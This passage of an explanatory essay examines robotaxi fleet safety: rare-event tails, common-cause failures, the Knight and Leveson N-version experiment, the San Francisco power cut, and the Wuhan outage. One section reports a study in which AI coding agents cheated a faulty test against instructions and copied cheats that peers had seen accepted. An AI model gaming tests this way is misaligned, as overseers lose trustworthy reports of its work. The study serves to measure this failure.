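Recurring failures are also more likely to become public. A mistake that recurs produces citations, videos and eventually a recall. If a thousand different oddities each caused one harmless mistake, most would go unnoticed outside the company. The recall record could therefore look as it does even if the tail of rare events were very long.

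### The rate of new kinds of event

To find out how long the tail is, researchers would need to know how often the fleet meets a kind of surprise that it has never met before. Koopman's two worlds would already look different at Waymo's present mileage. With one surprise per million miles and no repairs, the logs after 271 million miles would contain roughly:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
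|---|---|---|
| Surprises recorded | 271 | 271 |
| Different kinds among them | 93 | Almost 271 |
| Average distance to the next new kind | 15 million miles | 1 million miles |

If the number of new kinds of surprise per million miles fell steadily towards zero, that would support the developers, while a levelling off would fit Koopman's ceiling better. A curve that fell at first and then flattened would suggest a mixture, and the height of the flat part would show how much risk further driving was unlikely to remove.

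Someone would have to decide in advance which events count as the same kind. A company could make the curve fall by using broad categories, such as "behaviour near buses", and a critic could keep it high by treating every street corner as different. One workable rule is to group two events if the same repair would have prevented both. The remote assistant's mistake in Austin would then be a new kind, because the November 2025 software fix did not address it. A power cut that stranded dozens of cars would count as one surprise.

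The log would need to include harmless events, because neither the school-bus recall nor the closed-lane incidents involved a reported collision. Researchers would also need to plot separate curves for city streets, freeways and bad weather. Otherwise, expanding to a new city or road type could raise the overall rate even while surprises on familiar streets were running out. Each entry should include the software version, so researchers could tell new traffic situations from faults that an update had introduced.

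The log should include a separate count of failures that recur after a repair. A curve that counts only new kinds of events would include closed freeway lanes once and miss the later failures of the same kind. The log should also include a rating of how much harm each event could have caused, since a fleet that encounters fewer surprises may still have a severe one ahead.

Recalls are a poor public substitute for such a log. In its first 100 million miles, Waymo recalled its software over a badly towed truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the last of these recalls, which affected 1,212 vehicles. In the next 171 million miles, Waymo recalled its software over school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Even if that list is complete, it contains three new kinds of problem in each period, or one per 33 million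 miles and then one per 57 million. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce an apparent improvement at least this large about two times in five. Waymo also decides when to file most recalls, and it added freeways during the second period.

The company presumably already has most of the necessary records, since its field safety committee reviews individual events. NHTSA could ask for a count of new and repeated kinds of events, broken down by mileage and type of road, and have outside engineers check the categories. It could then publish the curves while keeping incident details confidential.

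## Do failures stay independent when every vehicle runs the same software?

Counting surprises per million miles assumes that each car's mistakes are independent of every other car's. That is reasonable when one car misreads one street corner, but less so when 800 cars in one city run the same program, use the same mobile networks and ask the same small group of people for help. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several parts or vehicles fail together. Risk calculations often leave out such failures because assuming independence makes the arithmetic much easier.

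### What the assumption of independence saves

Two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. A designer can then multiply their probabilities. Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles, and each fails in one hour out of every 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours.

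Now suppose that 1 per cent of failures come from something that disables both channels, such as a faulty power supply. Such a failure happens about once in a million hours, so joint failures are a hundred times as common as they would be if the channels failed independently, although neither channel has become less reliable.

| Design | All channels fail together, if independent | If 1 per cent of failures share a cause |
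|---|---|---|
| Two channels | Once in 100 million hours | Once in 1 million hours |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable | Once in 10 billion hours | Once in 10 million hours |
| Three channels | Once in 1 trillion hours | Once in 1 million hours |

On paper, the third channel makes the car 10,000 times safer. If the shared cause disables all three, it adds almost nothing.

Assuming independence also reduces the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, a designer needs 30,000 failure-free hours to show that one channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours. Showing directly that both channels fail together less than once in 100 million hours takes 300 million failure-free hours. A designer who assumes independence can run the short test on each channel and claim the result of the long one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software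 Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority's answer. Some software engineers hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

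Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

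The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in about 7 of every 10,000 cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

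Programmers working separately had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

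Voting still reduced failures. A table in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* shows that a vote among three of the programs failed about 4 times in 100,000 cases on average, while a single program failed about 17 times as often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million cases, which is 30 to 40 times less often than it did.

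Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. These critics had objected to the experiment's "casual programming process" and thought 200 acceptance tests far too few. The critics' own study, which used a stricter method, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' published experiments, though they conceded that one comparison might be unfair because that experiment may have used harder test cases. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, since two different faults can make programs fail on the same difficult input. Their best evidence came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group made the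 same measurement on 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence.

Another objection, from Mark Joseph, is harder to dismiss. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs make the same error, since otherwise their disagreement shows that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the machine can safely give no answer. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed, which is safe for trains. The equivalent for a robotaxi is to stop, which is usually safer for one car than for several hundred at once.

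Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they studied, not that N-version programming never works. Their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. A robotaxi fleet that runs a single version lacks even the diversity of separately written programs, so every car has the same software faults.

### Whether cameras and radar back each other up

Developers of self-driving cars make a similar argument about sensors. Mobileye's 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proposes separate detection systems based on cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The car uses the result that most of the systems agree on. The paper argues that the systems make mistakes for different reasons. Bad weather can hide an object from a camera but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but not a camera. On this basis,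 developers who want fewer than one sensing error in a billion could test each system separately on about 100,000 examples, instead of testing the combined system on about a billion.

Mobileye's engineers did not assume perfect independence. They allowed for some dependence with a factor c:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If failures are perfectly independent, c is 1, and in the example where 1 per cent of failures share a cause, it is about 100. The physics gives good reason to expect a smaller c for a camera and a radar than for two cameras, but only for failures in sensing. In the Tempe crash, Uber's radar detected the pedestrian but the software mishandled the detections, so a better radar would not have helped. Different sensors can also miss the same object, as Serve found when its robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter.

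A company can measure c by running both systems on the road. Showing that they miss the same obstacle less than once in a million hours would take 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, about 300 days without a joint miss. But joint misses are hard to detect. A company that looks only for disagreements between the systems will never find a joint miss, because two systems that both miss a pane of glass agree. According to Knight and Leveson, some early experiments on N-version programming had the same flaw, because the researchers counted an answer as correct whenever two programs gave it. The company therefore needs other evidence, such as people reviewing a sample of the video.

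### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

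In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes how the day went:

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
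| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and tries to get its cars off the streets |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

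One passenger's car stopped at a crossing full of pedestrians, a minute from his destination. He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, states that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

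Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and he called the event an "operational management failure". Each car behaved cautiously, requested help and waited, as its designers intended. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company "treats each AV as independent rather than as part of a broader system". He suspected that companies also manage their queues of requests badly, making delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, so the risk was known before the event.

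The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, 70 available assistants could have handled them all in 100 minutes. The total number of requests was therefore manageable over an afternoon and evening, but too many arrived at once.

### How a queue of requests grows

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 15 remote assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer. These figures are invented and do not describe Waymo's operation.

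On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours. The assistants receive 8.3 requests a minute, so about eight of them are busy at a time. If the cars' requests are independent, about 3 per cent have to wait, for nine seconds on average. The chance that 100 cars need help at any given moment is then less than 1 in 10⁶⁰, and a manager who trusted that figure would see no reason to plan for so many requests.

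During a power cut, each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. At first, 100 requests arrive each minute and the assistants answer 15. After ten minutes, more than 500 cars are standing still. The queue then levels off, because a stopped car makes no requests. Answering 15 requests a minute keeps only 15 × 10 = 150 cars moving, so about 850 are waiting at any time, each for almost an hour.

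| Remote assistants | Cars driving | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | 850 |
| 30 | 300 | 700 |
| 60 | 600 | 400 |
| 91 | 909 | 91 |

With 91 assistants, cars stand still only while they receive help. The company could get nearly the same result with its original 15 assistants by reducing requests by about 85 per cent, to one per car every 66 minutes.

Waymo mainly chose to reduce its cars' requests for remote assistance. By the end of January 2026, it had an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and could mark an area as blacked out so that cars there would ask less often. In March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the supervisors that it had set up a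 way to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity.

The arithmetic supports these changes, but marking a blackout helps only with dark signals. It also creates a new shared cause of failure, because if someone marks the wrong area, every car there may skip a check it should have made.

### A crowd and a lost connection

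On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymos stranded in traffic in the Presidio. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. Many people in the area lost phone service, and Koopman told the station that a car with no connection cannot get help. He said Waymo had only a few dozen assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once even if the cars were connected.

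Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that immobilised autonomous vehicles had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

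Waymo was not the only cause of the jam. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that more visitors arrived than expected, many in their own cars. Uber, which blamed Waymo in a letter, is also a competitor. The stranded robotaxis probably made a bad jam worse, but no published evidence shows by how much. The fix for dark traffic signals could not have helped, because this time the same crowd and overloaded phone network affected all the cars.

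An even more sudden stoppage had happened in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that calls to the police began at 8.57 p.m. and that nobody was injured. The Chinese outlet 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) adds that other drivers ran into the back of some stopped cars and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

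数智研究社 attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions an automated message in one car giving a "network issue" as the cause. Baidu had not published the cause or its repairs by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

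If that account is right, extra assistants would have made no difference. A rule to stop when the connection fails is a sensible minimal risk condition for one car with a broken antenna, but when the platform fails, the same rule stops every car at once, including those on elevated roads.

*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan around early August. A draft national standard would require a car to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself. That would remove one shared dependence, but the car would then have to make decisions alone that Waymo wanted a human to check.

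### Copies that influence one another

In Wuhan and San Francisco, something outside the cars stopped many of them at once. Copies of one program can also cause each other's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told the agent to report a task it could not complete and forbade tricks, such as writing code that just returns the answer the test expects.

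Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of one another's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. These agents all ran the same model under the same ban. A company might give a task to three such agents and trust whatever two of them agree on. Two or more will cheat in about 1.4 per cent of tasks if each cheats independently 7 per cent of the time, and in 99 per cent of tasks if each cheats 94 per cent of the time.

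Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once the system had approved a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted.

The effect depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, from a different developer, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which suggests a mixed team would be harder to corrupt. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival OpenAI model.

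These results show that testing one copy alone can badly underestimate how often a group will fail. They are not direct evidence about traffic, because robotaxis do not read one another's code. Cars do influence each other in simpler ways, as when one stopped robotaxi blocks the next. A company that trains its software on its own fleet's driving could also spread a mistake that had passed the company's checks.

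### Tests aimed at shared causes

Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them or make them less likely. An architect of a robotaxi fleet could start by listing everything the cars share, such as the software, maps, cloud platform, phone networks, charging sites and remote assistants, and then ask what the whole fleet would do if each one failed for an hour.

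A fleet-level drill can test this on the real organisation. Smart Cities Dive quotes a proposal that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. The cheapest drill needs no cars. The company sends its assistants several hundred recorded requests within ten minutes and measures how long the last request waits for an answer. For the invented fleet, an hour-long drill would use 15 hours of staff time, and other people would have to answer the real requests meanwhile. The drill doesn't depend on what causes the overload, so it would have helped prepare for both the power cut and the fireworks. Cutting the connection to real cars would also show where they stop, but the company would need a closed site to avoid blocking a street, and would lose fares while the cars were out of service.

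Staged updates limit how many cars a new software fault can reach. Suppose an update causes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles, and the company needs four weeks to find and repair the fault. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would make about 80 such mistakes in that time. If only 5 per cent of the cars had the update, they would make about four. But staging delays the discovery of faults. The small group would need three weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering the fault at least once, whereas the whole fleet would need about a day. Staging also delays improvements, such as a repair that keeps cars from passing stopped school buses. And it cannot reveal a fault that appears only during a power cut unless one happens during the trial.

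Running different software on different cars is the most expensive of these measures. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the traditional cost of N versions at about N times that of one, but notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. They have not made road testing cheaper, and by RAND's method each version would need its own 275 million miles without a death. Two versions would have to split the fleet's miles. Versions written by one language model may also share more mistakes than those written by the 27 students.

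Even two different versions of the software would still share the same assistants. In the invented power cut, suppose that half the cars run software that asks for help every ten minutes, while the other half still ask only once every two hours. About 490 cars would then be waiting at any time, instead of 850. Roughly 110 of them would be from the half that had no trouble with dark signals, because their occasional requests join the same queue. Reserving a few assistants for those cars would get most of them moving again, but the other cars would wait longer.
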